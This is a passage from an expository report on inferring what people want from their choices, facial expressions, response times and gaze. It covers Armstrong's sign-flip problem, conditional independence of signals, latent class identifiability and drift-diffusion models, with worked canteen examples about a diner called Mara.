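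Armstrong then makes the more radical claim that when we say what someone prefers, we are taking a stance towards them, meaning an interpretation we choose for some purpose, rather than stating a fact about the world. He compares this with the "intentional stance" of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who suggested treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do. Armstrong's "preference stance" is meant instead to find out what people want so that we can give it to them. This stance can go wrong even if all the predictions are correct.

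A commenter called Veedrac accepted that simplicity can't separate a formal goal and planner from the same pair with both signs flipped. But Veedrac thought it might still separate a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who pursues bad outcomes in a perfectly backwards way. Armstrong replied that the first description is easier for us because we already have the empathy machinery. "Thor is angry" once seemed a natural explanation of the weather, although it is much more complicated than electromagnetism. He thinks a superintelligent AI that predicted human behaviour perfectly could still conclude, without being wrong, that people are fully rational.

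A defender of direct perception must hold that Mara's distaste is a fact about her, because otherwise her companion would have nothing to see. Armstrong's theorem doesn't refute this, because a question can have an answer even if observations don't settle it. For example, a definite number of people ate soup in Rome on a particular day in the reign of Augustus, though nobody can now find out how many.

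Armstrong has a reply, because Mara's case differs from that of the Romans who ate soup that day. They made a physical difference to the world, while the two accounts in a sign flip can describe the same Mara, down to the last neuron. A realist therefore has to say what about her makes one account correct. Krueger and Overgaard could point to the combination of brain activity, feeling and facial expression that, on their view, makes up distaste. Armstrong could accept that Mara has all of these and still ask why, if we haven't already taken the preference stance, we should count them as not wanting the soup.

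On either view, someone who wants to learn Mara's goal from her face needs a rule that connects the two. The views differ on what it means to get that rule wrong. Suppose an alien with a reversed empathy module watches the lunch, predicts everything Mara does and concludes that she loves the soup. The realist can say that the alien is mistaken about her. Armstrong can say that the alien's module gives a different answer from ours and Mara's own, and that we shouldn't use it if we want to help her.

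## When a second signal adds independent information

When an observer cannot trust one signal, how much a second one helps depends on whether the two are independent. If Mara orders a dish, smiles at it and praises it, her companion has three reasons to think that she likes it. But if those signals share a source, together they may be worth little more than one, like the accounts of three witnesses who copied their story from the same person. "Independent" has several meanings, and two signals can be independent in one sense but not in another.

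### Three meanings of independence

Signals may come from *separate mechanisms*, as when Mara's hand picks up the bowl and her facial muscles produce the smile. They may be *conditionally independent* given the goal, so that once we know what she wants, knowing one signal doesn't help us predict the other. Or they may rest on *separate assumptions*. We interpret her order by assuming she chooses competently, and her smile by assuming she smiles at what she likes.

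Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, argue that many philosophers of science have relied on separate mechanisms and assumptions when they needed conditional independence. In one of their examples, half the suspects in a murder case come from La Jolla, California. The murderer left a blond hair and type A blood. Of the suspects from La Jolla, 60 per cent are blond, 60 per cent have type A blood, and 20 per cent have both. Among the other suspects, all three figures are 40 per cent. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50 to 60 per cent, but the two together lower it to 33 per cent. This happens because hair colour and blood type are linked among the suspects, even though the laboratory tests for them have no important assumption in common.

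Signals from one mechanism can also be conditionally independent. Suppose Mara tastes the same soup on Monday and Thursday. The same muscles react both times, but if her misleading reactions come from passing distractions, a misleading smile on Monday doesn't make one on Thursday more likely.

Taking both smiles as signs that she likes the soup still assumes that her face is sincere. Suppose her companion thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it is, and a 10 per cent chance that it is reversed, so that she smiles at food she dislikes. If the companion starts with even odds that she likes the soup, no number of smiles can raise them above 9 to 1, because more smiles don't make a reversed face any less likely. Evidence that doesn't depend on her face, such as her order, can raise the odds further.

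A shared assumption does no harm if it is well established. Stegenga and Menon give the example of wave optics, which several instruments may rely on without concern. A shared assumption matters when it is doubtful. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists saw a new structure inside bacteria, the "mesosome", with both light and electron microscopes. Most later concluded that their sample preparation had created it.

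### Known accuracies

Suppose the canteen hands out samples of new dishes, and Mara likes half of them. She orders 90 per cent of the dishes she likes and 10 per cent of those she dislikes. She smiles at 70 per cent of the samples she likes and 30 per cent of those she dislikes. Guessing that she likes a dish if she orders it, and dislikes it if she doesn't, is therefore right 90 per cent of the time. Guessing from whether she smiles is right 70 per cent of the time.

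If she orders a dish, the odds that she likes it are 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. She is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as likely to smile if she likes the dish as if she doesn't. If the order and the smile are conditionally independent given whether she likes the dish, the odds after both are 9 × 7/3 = 21 to 1. The probability that she likes the dish rises from 90 to about 95 per cent.

Now suppose she orders dishes she dislikes only when her companion has recommended them, and tends to smile at those dishes for the same reason. Take 100 dishes she likes and 100 she dislikes. She both orders and smiles at 63 of those she likes. She orders 10 of those she dislikes and smiles at 30, as before, but politeness can change how many of the 10 she orders are also among the 30 she smiles at.

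| Of the 10 disliked dishes she orders, she smiles at | Odds that she likes a dish she orders and smiles at |
|---|---|
| 3 (conditional independence) | 63 to 3, or 21 to 1 |
| 7 | 63 to 7, or 9 to 1 |
| all 10 | 63 to 10, or 6.3 to 1 |
| none | 63 to 0, a certainty |

If she smiles at seven of the ten, her smile adds nothing to her order, and if she smiles at all ten, it makes the order less convincing. Each signal is still as accurate as before, so someone who knows only the two accuracies cannot tell which row applies and will give odds of 21 to 1 in every case.

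In the last row, dependence makes the pair of signals stronger. This would happen if Mara were polite enough to order a bad dish but unable to smile at it. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) describes a widespread belief that independent evidence gives stronger support, and a related worry that dependence makes people overconfident. That worry fits the middle rows but not the last one. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, also finds that more independence doesn't always strengthen confirmation. He models unreliable sources as systematically biased, whereas Bovens and Hartmann had earlier modeled them as answering at random. Systematic bias seems more realistic for faces, since people don't smile politely at random.

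Smiles and orders may share causes other than politeness. Liking comes in degrees, so Mara may smile at a dish she loves and order it, but do neither for one she mildly likes. A cheerful mood could also make her smile more and order more adventurously.

Whether something counts as a shared cause depends on what the observer wants to know. If the observer only wants to know whether Mara likes the taste, her wish to please is a nuisance that links the two signals. But her wish to please is part of the answer if the question is what she wants overall. The signals may then be independent once we know both her taste and her wish to please, but the observer has to distinguish four possibilities instead of two.

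### Unknown accuracies

Nobody gives Mara's companion these percentages. The companion can still use agreement among several signals to estimate how accurate her smile is, without already knowing what she really likes.

The standard tool is a latent class model, in which each case (here, a dish) belongs to one of several hidden classes (here, "liked" and "disliked"), and the observed signals are conditionally independent given the class. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) examines when the frequencies of the signals determine everything else in such a model.

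An order and a smile can occur in four combinations. The frequencies of these combinations must add up to one, so they supply three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns: the share of dishes Mara likes and, for each signal, its probability when she likes the dish and when she doesn't. Two signals are therefore too few to determine all five. If the companion also notes whether she praises the dish, there are eight combinations, which supply seven independent numbers for seven unknowns.

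Equal counts don't guarantee a solution, but a simple case shows how one can arise. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, use the following method to combine unreliable labels, such as several programs' guesses about whether a frame of television news shows an interview with Bernie Sanders. Let Y be +1 if Mara likes the dish and −1 if she doesn't, and let each signal v be +1 if it suggests liking and −1 if it suggests dislike. The product vY is +1 when the signal is right and −1 when it is wrong. Its average, a, measures the signal's strength, and equals the signal's accuracy minus its error rate. Suppose that each signal is right equally often for liked and disliked dishes:

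- Her order is right 90 per cent of the time, so a₁ = 0.8.
- Her remark is right 80 per cent of the time, so a₂ = 0.6.
- Her smile is right 70 per cent of the time, so a₃ = 0.4.

The companion can't observe Y, but can multiply one signal by another. Since Y² = 1, the product v₁v₂ equals (v₁Y)(v₂Y), and under conditional independence its average is a₁a₂. The companion would therefore find these averages:

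- Order and remark: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 (they agree about 74 per cent of dishes).
- Order and smile: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 (they agree about 66 per cent).
- Remark and smile: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 (they agree about 62 per cent).

Multiplying the two averages that involve the order, and dividing by the one that doesn't, leaves the square of the order's strength:

a₁² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64

So a₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8. The same calculation gives ±0.6 for the remark and ±0.4 for the smile, and the three strengths must have the same sign because all three averages are positive. The signals are therefore right either 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time or 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time. In the second case, Mara mostly orders, praises and smiles at what she dislikes.

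Agreement among the signals thus determines how informative each one is, but not whether it indicates that Mara likes or dislikes a dish. This is the same sign flip as before, limited to her opinions of dishes. Allman and colleagues treat it as an instance of "label swapping", since exchanging the names of the hidden classes never changes the data. This is a minor inconvenience for a statistician who only wants to sort cases into two groups, but someone choosing Mara's lunch needs to know which group contains the dishes she likes.

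A single outside fact can settle the direction. Fu and colleagues note that if we know the sign of one signal's strength, we can work out the others from the averages. They also offer a weaker assumption, that the signals are better than chance on average. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, assume that more than half of the signals are better than chance. Their equations also imply that a known, uneven base rate would be enough. If we knew that Mara likes three-quarters of new dishes, the larger hidden class would have to be the dishes she likes. But we would have to learn that rate some other way.

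The general result comes from a theorem that the mathematician Joseph Kruskal published in 1977. For each of three signals, write a table with one row per hidden class, giving the probability of every value the signal can take. Let I be the largest number such that any I rows of the table are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. With r classes, all of which occur, the frequencies determine the whole model, apart from the names of the classes, if

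I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2

For two classes, the right-hand side is 6 and no I can exceed 2, so each must equal 2. This means each signal must behave differently for liked and disliked dishes. If Mara's smile were pure noise, it would not help separate the strengths of the other two signals. Rhodes (2009) points out in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* that the condition is sufficient but not necessary in general.

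More hidden classes require more signals. Allman and colleagues show that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no signals are enough for r classes, except for a negligible set of coincidental values. The brackets mean rounding up. Three signals are therefore enough for two classes, and five are enough for the four classes formed by combining whether Mara likes the dish with whether she is being polite. Having at least as many observable numbers as unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution. Allman and colleagues cite a model by Leo Goodman with three classes and four yes-or-no signals, which has 14 unknowns and 15 observable numbers but infinitely many solutions.

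The data must also include both kinds of dish. If Mara tastes only one soup and her opinion of it never changes, her companion can learn how often she smiles at that soup, but not how often she would smile at something she felt differently about. The companion therefore has to pool data from many dishes, or many people, and assume the signals are about equally accurate across them.

### Agreement about the wrong thing

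Suppose Mara usually orders, praises and smiles at whatever her companion has recommended, whether she likes it or not. Her signals agree most of the time, so the calculation rates all three as reliable. But they are reliable signals of what her companion recommended rather than what she likes. The model's hidden class is whatever makes the signals agree, which need not be Mara's preferences. Knowing that people generally smile at things they like wouldn't reveal the mistake.

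Psychologists who test personality have long had to work out whether a second measure adds independent information. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, define reliability as agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity as agreement between very different ways. They treat independence between methods as a matter of degree. In a 1934 study they discuss, pupils rated one another and also took a word-association test. The pupils' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with the test's measure of courtesy. The agreement between the courtesy and honesty ratings therefore apparently came from the shared method rather than a link between the two traits.

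Campbell and Fiske recommend measuring several traits by several methods. A bias that two methods share will raise the correlations between different traits as well as between two measures of the same trait. In the canteen, the companion could note Mara's reactions to the music as well as the food. If her smiles at the food correlate with her praise for the music as strongly as with her praise for the food, politeness or good humour may explain both correlations. If they correlate mainly with her praise for the food, the two signals share something specific to the food.

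What they share might still not be her taste, since someone who is polite only about food would pass this check. Campbell and Fiske concede that evidence of relative validity may be all one can hope for in practice, meaning evidence that two measures of a trait share something beyond the bias of their methods. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, which revises their framework 65 years on, lists ambiguity between traits and methods among the problems that have held back modern statistical versions.

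### One premise in place of many

If conditional independence holds, an observer needs only a weak premise about direction, for example that Mara's face, voice and choices are right more often than not. The observer no longer needs a separate premise about how accurate they are.

A sceptic can accept this and still claim that observations alone leave Mara's goal open, because conditional independence is itself a linking assumption. It excludes every pairing of planner and expression rule in which something other than the goal drives both her choices and her face. Without it, the sceptic can always attribute the agreement between the two signals to another cause. For example, Armstrong says in *Learning human preferences* that one of the simplest explanations of everything a person does and says is that they are fully rational and their statements are mere "speech acts", like a dishonest politician's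 speech. On that reading, Mara's praise and her order might agree because both serve the same hidden purpose.

Sammy Martin, a commenter on that post, is more hopeful about combining signals and suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, since the two often have different biases. For example, people's actions are more impatient than their stated preferences. Whatever stays the same across both is more likely to be a preference, and whatever changes is more likely to be a bias. Martin expects this to reduce the number of normative assumptions but not remove them, and says that how much it reduces them is an empirical question. The proposal seems sound for biases that affect only one of the two, but a wish to impress others could affect both.

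Defenders of direct perception can supply the missing direction. It would be enough for Mara's companion to really see her dislike on a few occasions, without having to see how accurate any signal is. But if people perceive a smile, a tone and a posture as a single whole, as the Gestalt proposal holds, the companion's impression counts as one signal, and two more must come from elsewhere.

Those who treat expression as evidence under a model of the mind can use the result to estimate likelihoods from the signals themselves instead of from human judges. The formula Wu and colleagues used already assumes a form of conditional independence, because it multiplies a factor for Grace's first reaction by a factor for her second. If Grace has a naturally glum face, she will look unhappy both times whatever she wants, and the formula will count the same glumness twice.

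### Testing the condition

Three yes-or-no signals can barely test conditional independence, because estimating the model's seven unknowns takes all seven observable numbers. A fourth signal gives 15 observable numbers for nine unknowns, which leaves six to test the assumption.

Suppose the companion also notes whether Mara finishes each sample, a signal that is right 60 per cent of the time and so has a strength of 0.2. The companion can now calculate the strength of her order from three trios of signals, and if all four signals are conditionally independent, each trio gives 0.8. But suppose politeness affects both her remarks and her smiles, so that the average of their product is 0.44 instead of 0.24. The trio of order, remark and smile then gives about 0.59, while the other two still give 0.8. This mismatch shows that the signals are not all conditionally independent and suggests that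 the remarks and smiles are the dependent pair. Fu and colleagues take the mean or median of the trios' estimates, which is sensible for estimating a strength but would hide the mismatch.

This check can't detect a cause that acts on all four signals the way liking would. If recommendations drive everything Mara does at the counter, all the trios will agree. The companion could instead vary the suspected cause, by recommending dishes at random or letting her taste them alone. If her smiles and orders agree much less when nobody has recommended anything, politeness was probably producing some of the agreement. Such experiments test only the causes someone has thought of.

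The most direct test of conditional independence would be to hold the goal fixed and see whether the signals still vary together. For example, we could check whether, among dishes Mara certainly dislikes, she smiles more often at the ones she orders. This again requires a separate way of finding out what she dislikes, and Stegenga and Menon doubt that scientists can usually tell whether conditional independence holds.

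## Hesitation and gaze during a choice

Economists have proved that the time a person takes to choose can reveal preferences that choice frequencies don't determine. The main theorem is in *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021). It relies on a weak assumption about how decision time relates to preference. People must decide faster when they prefer one option more strongly, but the observer doesn't have to know how much faster.

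### What choice frequencies leave open

People who face the same choice repeatedly don't always pick the same option, and economists usually account for this by adding noise to utility. Let x be how much more the soup appeals to Mara than the salad at a particular lunch. Because of the noise, x varies from lunch to lunch, and she takes the soup whenever x is above zero. Her preference is the average of x, which equals u(soup) − u(salad).

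Her choice frequencies show how often x is above zero, but not its average. For example, she might find the soup better by 1 at 60 lunches out of 100, and the salad better by 3 at the other 40. She takes soup more often, but the average of x is (60 × 1 − 40 × 3)/100 = −0.6, so she prefers salad. In an earlier version of the paper, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) prove that if a person sometimes picks each option, an observer can never tell from the frequencies which one the person prefers without assuming something about the shape of the noise. They add that specialists already knew this.

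If the noise in Mara's choices is symmetric, as is usually assumed, she prefers whatever she chooses more than half the time. But asymmetric noise can arise naturally. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe someone whose appetite for risk varies evenly over a certain range, and who must choose between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. This person takes the sure payment 60 per cent of the time, even though the gamble has the higher utility on average.

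What the average means depends on where the noise comes from. If Mara misjudges the dishes from day to day, the average is what she really wants, but if her tastes change from day to day, she may prefer salad on average and still be right to take the soup at 60 lunches.

### What decision times add

The theorem assumes that a decision takes r(|x|) seconds, where r falls as |x| rises. Psychologists call r the chronometric function. In this report's terms, r is an expression rule, and the observer knows only that it is decreasing. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) describes the laboratory evidence for this pattern as vast and also cites evidence from ordinary life, such as journal editors taking longer over papers whose quality makes the decision close.

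If Mara's taste for salad were rare but strong, she would choose salad quickly and soup slowly. Slow salad choices would therefore count against that explanation. To make this precise, let p be the share of lunches at which she takes soup, F_soup(t) the share of her soup choices that she makes within t seconds, and F_salad(t) the same share for salad. The theorem says that she likes soup at least as much as salad if

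p · F_soup(t) ≥ (1 − p) · F_salad(t) for every t.

In other words, we can pick any time limit and count only the lunches at which she decided within it. If she chose soup at least as often as salad under every limit, she doesn't prefer salad. If she also chose soup more often under at least one limit, she prefers soup.

The proof is short. Mara decides within t seconds exactly when |x| reaches some strength v, so the condition says that for every v, she favours soup by at least v as often as she favours salad by at least v, or more often. The average of x can be written as

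u(soup) − u(salad) = ∫₀^∞ [P(x > v) − P(x < −v)] dv,

and the condition stops the bracket from ever being negative. The function r doesn't appear in this formula, which is why nobody needs to know its exact shape.

Here are two possible records of 100 lunches, with the same choices but different timing:

| Mara has decided within | Record 1: soup | Record 1: salad | Record 2: soup | Record 2: salad |
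|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 15 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 seconds | 40 | 20 | 30 | 35 |
| Any time | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

If soup also leads at all the times between those shown, we can infer from the first record that she prefers soup. We can't tell from the second which she prefers, because she chooses salad more often when she decides quickly but soup more often overall. To tell, we would need to know how much stronger her preference is when she decides in one second instead of three.

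The theorem also requires the chronometric function to be the same for both dishes. If the soup is nearer to the till, Mara may pick it up sooner without wanting it more.

### Snacks, defaults and circular preferences

Benkert and colleagues report that the researchers who proved the theorem applied it to an experiment in which 31 people chose between snacks. The theorem let them identify a preference from slightly more than 60 per cent of the noisy choices without assuming anything about the shape of the noise.

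A second theorem lets us predict choices nobody has observed. It assumes symmetric noise and builds on an idea that the economists Krajbich, Oud and Fehr proposed in 2014. If Mara quickly takes soup over bread but takes salad over bread only after some thought, she probably prefers soup to salad. Her choices and decision times both vary, so we need a rule for deciding which choice is quicker. One version compares the time within which she chooses soup at half of all soup-or-bread lunches with the corresponding time for salad. She prefers the dish with the shorter time.

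In the snack experiment, the researchers predicted how each person would choose between pairs of 17 snacks, using only that person's choices and response times when each snack was paired with one reference snack. About 80 per cent of the predictions were correct, compared with about 74 per cent for a standard model that used choices but not response times. Some pairs were easy to predict because the person usually chose one snack over the reference and the reference over the other. When only response times could separate the two snacks, about 65 per cent of the predictions were correct.

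Response times can also help when something pushes people towards one answer, as the companion's recommendation may push Mara towards the soup. Benkert and colleagues used an experiment in which about 600 people said whether they would get a Covid vaccination. The default was an appointment for one group and no appointment for another, while a third group had no default. The share who stayed unvaccinated was 30.3 per cent when the default was an appointment, 34.2 per cent when it was no appointment and 33.5 per cent when there was no default.

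Benkert and colleagues tried to recover the last figure from the other two groups. They assumed that an indifferent person accepts either default equally quickly. On this assumption, anyone who accepts a default faster than that truly wants it, and anyone who accepts it more slowly or rejects it truly wants the other option. They set the indifferent person's time so that both groups implied the same share of people who don't want the vaccination. This gave an estimate of 33.8 per cent, closer to the actual figure than the 32.3 per cent from averaging the two groups.

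The match must be partly luck, because with roughly 200 people in each group, the sampling error on each share is about three percentage points. Benkert and colleagues redrew the two default groups at random 5,000 times. Their method came closest in 55 per cent of the draws, while averaging and a third method each came closest in 22 to 23 per cent.

Response times can even suggest that someone has no goal of the kind a reward function describes. Sometimes people choose a over b, b over c, and c over a. A reward function that gives each option a fixed number can't produce this circle. Noise can, but it should matter most in close decisions, which tend to be slow. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) examined two experiments with gambles. In one, participants' choices formed about 20 of 95 possible circles on average, and in 54 per cent of those circles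 every decision was faster than the participant's median. In the other, this was true of 90 per cent of the circles. A stricter analysis, based on an extension of the theorem, confirmed that a substantial share of the circles reflected people's preferences rather than noise.

### The drift-diffusion model

The theorem says little about why close decisions take longer. The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use widely, gives an explanation. It treats a decision as the gradual build-up of evidence for one of two options:

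1. The evidence starts at zero. Positive values favour soup and negative values favour salad.
2. It moves towards the better option at an average speed v, called the drift. The drift is the difference in reward between the two dishes.
3. Random noise pushes it up and down along the way. With "unit noise", the random part has a standard deviation of √t after t seconds.
4. The person takes soup when the evidence reaches +a and salad when it reaches −a. A cautious person has a larger a.

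When the drift is small, the evidence wanders for longer before reaching a boundary, and it is more likely to reach the wrong one. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the formulas for the probability of choosing soup and the mean decision time:

P(soup) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

E[T] = (a/v) · tanh(av)

The first formula contains a and v only as the product av, so choices can't separate a mild preference from haste. To use the times as well, score each soup choice as +1 and each salad choice as −1. The mean score is tanh(av), and dividing it by the mean decision time leaves v/a. Here are two people who both like soup better:

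| | Mara | Her friend |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary a | 1 | 0.5 |
| Drift v | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chooses soup | 73% | 73% |
| Mean decision time (seconds) | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| Mean score divided by mean time | 0.5 | 2 |

Their choices show only that av = 0.5 for both. Multiplying this by v/a gives v², which is 0.25 for Mara and 1 for her friend. Her friend therefore wants soup twice as much but is less cautious when choosing.

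In the standard formula for noisy choice, doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. The boundary plays the role of β in this model, so decision times remove that ambiguity, but only relative to the noise. If the friend's noise, drift and boundary were all twice as large, the friend's choices and decision times would stay the same. Comparing the two people's drifts therefore assumes that their evidence is equally noisy.

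The observer also has to subtract the time spent reading the menu and reaching for the bowl. If this takes each person 0.3 seconds and the observer ignores it, Mara's drift comes out as 0.43 and her friend's as 0.66, so the friend seems to care only about one and a half times as much as Mara.

### Learning from response times

AI developers often learn what people want by asking them to compare two answers or images, and response times are attractive because they provide extra data without asking more questions. When one option is much better, choices become uninformative about how strongly someone prefers it. With a = 1, someone with a drift of 2 picks the better option 98.2 per cent of the time, and someone with a drift of 3 picks it 99.8 per cent of the time. It would take hundreds of choices to tell them apart. Their mean decision times are 0.48 and 0.33 seconds, a difference that is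 much easier to detect.

Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error in learning from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but much more slowly when the method also uses response times. Their formulas imply that response times help most when preferences are strong. For one comparison repeated many times, a choice-only method would need about 1.2 times as much data as one that also uses response times when the drift (the strength of the preference) is 0.5, 7 times as much when it is 2, and 34 times as much when it is 3.

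Sawarni and colleagues' method assumes the drift-diffusion model and one reward function shared by everyone. A simpler method would estimate the mean time for each comparison and divide by it, but any error in that estimate would directly affect the estimated reward. Their method adds a correction that makes small errors in the estimated times nearly cancel out. If the boundary a is unknown, the method learns the reward divided by a, so a hasty person seems to have stronger preferences than a cautious one with the same reward function. They tested the method on made-up data and on pairs of AI-generated images, but simulated the choices and times with the drift-diffusion model, so the tests show that the method works when its assumptions hold.

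*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) assumes less about how people decide. The choice z is +1 or −1, and t is the time it took. The method looks for the function g that minimises the average of tg²/2 − zg, which is the mean choice divided by the mean time. The observer needs a family of functions that includes this ratio, but doesn't need to know how the times are distributed. The method still works if the evidence starts at a random point, as it might if Mara sometimes reaches the counter already leaning towards soup.

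They also tested their approach on real decisions between money sooner and more money later. For each participant, they fitted a drift-diffusion model to 100 choices and their response times, then used it to predict 40 other choices. The predictions were wrong 6 per cent of the time on average, and the model did better than one fitted to choices alone. Including response times also made the participants look more patient, so it changed the estimates of their preferences as well as the precision of those estimates.

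*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times without modelling the decision process. It assumes only that faster answers mean stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons, such as those made by one person. The method ranks the comparisons in each group by speed, then fits a utility function that gives larger differences in utility between the options in faster comparisons. On artificial data with simulated response times, it needed 61 to 83 per cent as much data as a choice-only method to reach the same accuracy. Shuffling the times at random removed this advantage, which confirms that it came from the times.

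The saving is smaller than the one Sawarni and colleagues predict for strong preferences, but it depends on a weaker assumption. Someone collecting data from thousands of strangers might reasonably prefer the weaker assumption, because a distracted or unusually slow person won't distort anyone else's ranking.

### Other reasons for a slow answer

Kaufmann and colleagues point out that response times also depend on how quickly a person generally responds and how complex the task is. Mara may pause because the dishes appeal to her almost equally, because she can't read the menu, or because she has just remembered an unanswered email. Her companion, who knows how long she normally takes, can interpret the pause better than a stranger can.

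Benkert and colleagues suggest dividing each response time by the time the same person takes over a routine question, such as one about their age. This removes differences in people's general speed but not differences between decisions. Two soups may be easier to compare than a soup and a salad, even if the difference in value is the same. A reanalysis of the snack experiment by Benkert and colleagues found signs of such differences. Predictions were more accurate for pairs with a larger gap in response times, and their accuracy approached 100 per cent for the largest gaps. An observer can therefore allow for unknown differences between decisions by ignoring small gaps, but will then reach fewer conclusions.

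Another problem arises when researchers use speed to infer what kind of thinking produced a choice. Echenique and colleagues describe research that uses response times to separate instinctive answers from deliberate ones. This approach might classify people who give money away quickly as generous by instinct, even if they just found the decision easy.

If someone values another person's money half as much as their own, giving a stranger £10 is worth £5 to them, minus what they pay to give it.

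| Cost of the gift | Value of giving | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| £1 | +4 | gives, quickly |
| £4 | +1 | gives, slowly |
| £6 | −1 | refuses, slowly |
| £9 | −4 | refuses, quickly |

The person has the same goal in all four rows, and needn't have a separate instinct for generous or selfish decisions. Yet an experimenter who compared the first and third rows would find that generous decisions are faster than selfish ones, while one who compared the second and fourth would find that they are slower. The experimenter would have to account for how close each decision was before using speed to learn about instincts.

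### Strength without direction

Decision time shows how strongly someone prefers one option, but not which one. In the drift-diffusion model, the mean decision time is the same for drifts of 0.5 and −0.5. The direction of the preference comes from the assumption that people choose the option with the higher utility at that moment. If Mara reliably chose the dish she liked less, she could produce the same choices and times, and every preference inferred from the theorem would be reversed.

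This is the sign flip again, and decision times do not help rule it out. They do let researchers replace an assumption about noise, which nobody can observe directly, with an assumption about speed. That is progress, because researchers can test the new assumption by varying how close a decision is and seeing whether people slow down. The test is most convincing when the right answer is objective, as when people judge which of two lights is brighter.

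The same limit applies even when researchers infer preferences from response times alone. In *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times*, Chabris, Laibson and colleagues asked people to choose between one sum of money now and another later. They estimated how much each person discounts the future, first from choices alone and then from response times alone, and got nearly identical results. This can work because people are slowest when the two offers are worth about the same to them, so the slowest decisions show how much extra money makes up for a given delay. But the method assumes that people want more money rather than less.

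Habit is a more ordinary difficulty. If Mara takes soup every day without thinking, she decides quickly and consistently, and an observer who relies on speed will conclude that she strongly prefers it. Mara actually paused, which makes both habit and a strong overall preference for soup less likely. The pause fits a slight preference for soup, but also a wish to please her companion that only just outweighs her taste for salad. Likewise, the two versions of Alice the poker player might call equally quickly while wanting opposite things.

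### Where people look

Mara also glances at the salad before taking the soup. The simplest way to link gaze to goals is to assume that people look longer at what they like, or at what matters to them. Chang and colleagues assumed something similar when they recorded how long people spent reading each chatbot answer.

In *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used gaze to learn how much weight people give to different features. Thirty people compared mobile phone contracts while an eye tracker recorded how long they looked at each feature. Their model treated longer looking as a sign that the feature was important, and quicker decisions as a sign that the contracts differed more in value. Models using both signals matched people's preferences better than models without them.

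To combine the signals, Jiang and colleagues assumed that choices, response times and gaze were conditionally independent given the person's preferences. This makes the calculation manageable, but it is doubtful for total looking time, because time spent looking at the price is part of the time taken to decide. A tired participant would look longer at everything and answer more slowly. People may also look longer at a feature because it is hard to understand, so a complicated data allowance could hold the attention of someone who cares only about the price.

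A deeper problem is that looking may influence the choice. Echenique and colleagues describe an extension of the drift-diffusion model, which Krajbich and colleagues proposed in 2010, in which the drift changes with whatever the person is looking at. In a common version, the option that the person isn't looking at counts for only a fraction θ of its value:

- While Mara looks at the soup, the drift is u(soup) − θ · u(salad).
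- While she looks at the salad, the drift is θ · u(soup) − u(salad).

If θ = 1, gaze does not affect the choice. Suppose that θ = 0.5, the boundary is 1, and Mara values the soup at 1 and the salad at 1.2. If she switches rapidly between them and looks at each for half the time, the average drift is −0.15, and she chooses the soup about 43 per cent of the time. If a bright sign above the soup keeps her eyes on it for 70 per cent of the time, the average drift becomes +0.07, and she chooses it about 53 per cent of the time. Her gaze and her choices now both suggest that she prefers soup, although she prefers salad, and an observer who treated them as independent evidence would be especially confident in the wrong answer.

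People tend to choose what they look at longer. This could be because looking influences the choice, because people look longer at what they already prefer, or both. An experimenter can test whether looking influences the choice by randomly varying which dish people see for longer. If this changes what they choose, gaze belongs partly to the planner and isn't just an expression of the goal.

An observer who knew how gaze affects choice could still use gaze to infer preferences. Under the attentional model, Mara's looking at the salad can be evidence that she prefers the soup, whereas it would be evidence that she prefers the salad if we assumed that people look at what they want. Suppose she is equally likely to prefer either dish, values the one she prefers at 1.2 and the other at 1, and looks around for reasons unrelated to her tastes. If she divides her gaze equally and takes the soup,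 the probability that she prefers soup is about 57 per cent. If she spends 70 per cent of the time looking at the salad and still takes the soup, the probability rises to 59 per cent, because she chose the soup even though looking at the salad made her more likely to choose the salad.

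## How reliably faces, voices and movements go with goals

Researchers can test whether close decisions are slow, but testing whether people grimace at what they don't want is harder. Someone who infers Mara's goal from her grimace usually infers distaste first and then a preference for salad, but nobody can observe either the distaste or the preference.

Both steps can fail. Mara may grimace without feeling disgust, or feel disgust and keep a straight face. Even if the soup does disgust her, she may still prefer it to the salad because she finds the salad worse. How often either step fails matters on every view. The sceptic wants to know what would justify a linking assumption, direct perception works only if faces vary reliably with mental states, and the Bayesian observer needs a source for the likelihoods.

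### How often an emotion shows on the face

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) examines the "common view" that particular facial movements reveal anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. According to the paper, we can infer an emotion from an expression only if the expression is both reliable and specific. It is reliable if people usually make it when they feel the emotion, and specific if they seldom make it when they don't.

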